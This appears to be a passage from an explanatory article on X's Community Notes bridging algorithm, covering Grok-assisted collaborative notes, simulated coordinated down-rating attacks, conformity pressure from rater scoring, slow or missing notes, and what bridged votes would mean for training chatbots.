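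De and colleagues also looked at 285 revisions in which Grok adopted at least one suggestion. Scores rose more when Grok adopted a challenge to a claim, a comment on whether the note was needed, or an editing change. Criticisms of sources, which Grok adopted most often, had no clear effect. Scores rose less after suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The main reason appears to be that too few people rated them. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions, and the algorithm calculates a score only after at least five ratings. The median was 12 raters for other AI notes and 23 for human ones.

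Revising a note makes the shortage of ratings worse. X treats each version as a new note, so its ratings start again from zero, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward and using the ratings of people who rated both versions to estimate how others would have changed theirs. X could also remind earlier raters to rate the new version.

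The low success rate may also reflect the choice of posts. In about three-quarters of cases, nobody had proposed another note on the same post. These posts may be harder to write about or less noticed. Successful collaborative notes therefore often appear on posts that would otherwise have had none.

### Why blocking a note is easier than publishing one

Because a note needs support from both sides, either side can block it. Truong and colleagues tested how much this matters by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They gave each simulated note a true level of helpfulness, which nobody can know for real notes, and checked whether the algorithm published the helpful ones.

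In a small test where 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When each rater judged only a few notes, as on X, it withheld at least 30–40% of the helpful notes, even with honest raters and no political polarisation. When raters differed greatly in generosity, it withheld more than 80%. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from too few ratings rather than from the formula.

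The algorithm also published some notes it shouldn't have, particularly when the notes themselves were polarised. Many of these mistakes were minor. In the simplest case, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the ones the algorithm should have chosen.

Truong and colleagues then added dishonest raters who marked down every note they recognised as helpful. To catch such raters, the algorithm removes anyone whose ratings match the final result less than two-thirds of the time. This worked until dishonest raters made up about 12% of the total. Beyond that, they influenced the results enough to look accurate, so the filter stopped catching them. By then, no helpful notes were getting through.

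In another test, the dishonest raters targeted only helpful notes from one political side. They had to make up about 20% of all raters to block every such note, but between 5% and 19% was enough to block nine in ten, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they chose to judge. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, while notes from the other side were unaffected. Such a sudden drop could alert X to an attack, but only if X could reliably tell which side each note favoured.

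Five per cent of X's contributors would be tens of thousands of people. But a typical human-written note has only about 23 raters, so a group that agreed in advance which notes to mark down might need only a few votes on each. The simulations didn't test this, because they spread the attackers across all the notes. They also assume that attackers can recognise a helpful note. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on X itself.

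Bridging is therefore much better at stopping one side from publishing a note alone than at stopping it from suppressing one. Filters and limits on accounts, like those discussed for feedback buttons, could help prevent suppression, but a filter based on the final result has another drawback.

### Voting for the expected result

In September 2022, X began scoring contributors by whether their ratings matched a note's eventual status. A match raises the score and a mismatch lowers it, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. This removes careless raters, but it gives people a reason to vote for the result they expect.

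Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe this choice with a formula:

reported rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected result

ρ is the weight a person gives to their own view rather than to the result they expect. Suppose a contributor thinks a note deserves 0.2 but expects it to end up at 0.8. If ρ is 0.9, they report 0.26, and if ρ drops to 0.5, they report 0.5. The researchers assume that ρ is lower on controversial notes. They prove that the algorithm recovers a note's true helpfulness when everyone reports their own view, but this guarantee no longer holds once people adjust their ratings to the expected result.

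Copying is especially harmful to bridging, because the algorithm relies on disagreement to identify meaningful agreement. If members of the minority copy the majority, the algorithm records approval of a note from two opposed groups when only one of them approves of it.

Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs of this in X's data. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between a shared viewpoint and a favourable rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. People active before the change shifted more than newcomers.

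The change also coincided with less attention to divisive subjects. The share of minority contributors' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by about 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors. The proportion of notes with helpful status rose by 13.7 points for uncontroversial subjects but only 6.5 points for controversial ones, and both increases were partly due to X relaxing its definition of helpful status.

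These patterns are consistent with people playing it safe, but the researchers say their comparison of topics can't identify the cause. Elon Musk bought Twitter late that October, and Poynter reported that the number of notes per day more than tripled afterwards. A different mix of posts and users could also have altered the results.

As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are after allowing for their viewpoint. The algorithm would first fit the usual formula, then measure how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions. Someone typically off by 0.2 would count four times as much as someone typically off by 0.4. A person who always disagrees with the majority could keep full influence if their ratings are consistent.

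On real data, this method predicted the following week's ratings with an average error about 6% lower. That is a modest gain, and a method can predict ratings well without finding accurate notes. A partisan who always marks down the other side's notes is also highly predictable, so the method might reduce the pressure to conform while giving a determined attacker more weight.

### Shared mistakes and missing notes

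Earlier studies cited by Truong and colleagues suggest that the notes X publishes are generally accurate. This makes sense for claims that divide people politically, since each side has a reason to look for mistakes in a note the other side likes. In terms of the jury theorem, drawing on opposed groups makes some errors more independent.

Requiring agreement between opposed groups doesn't help with errors that both sides make, so a note repeating a common myth, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, could still get a high score. The algorithm also represents viewpoint with a single number. If the main division on a medical question is between patients and everyone else, or between young and old, agreement between left and right is weak evidence that the people who know most about the question agree.

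Many accurate notes never appear. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 reached helpful status. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed those notes. The problem is worst for divisive subjects, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*, because raters who disagree about an issue often can't agree that a post about it is misleading.

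The notes that do appear are often late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, but most people see a post within the first few hours. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those added after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%. X could publish more notes sooner by requiring less agreement. But ISD warns that trust in Community Notes may depend on how rarely the notes address controversial content, so publishing more could weaken the trust that makes them useful.

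X can leave a note unpublished when the two sides disagree about it, but a chatbot has to reply with something, even if no answer would satisfy both. Suppose an accurate answer about a vaccine gets an average rating of 0.9 from one group and 0.3 from the other, while a vague answer gets 0.7 from both. If the groups count equally, the accurate answer averages 0.6 and the vague one 0.7. Training on bridged votes would then teach the model to be vague about subjects on which one group is mistaken.

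Bridging, which requires agreement between opposed groups, works better for questions such as whether a summary of a political dispute is fair, where acceptance by both sides is a large part of what makes an answer good. For questions of fact, a developer would do better to use it only to choose among answers that have already passed a fact check.
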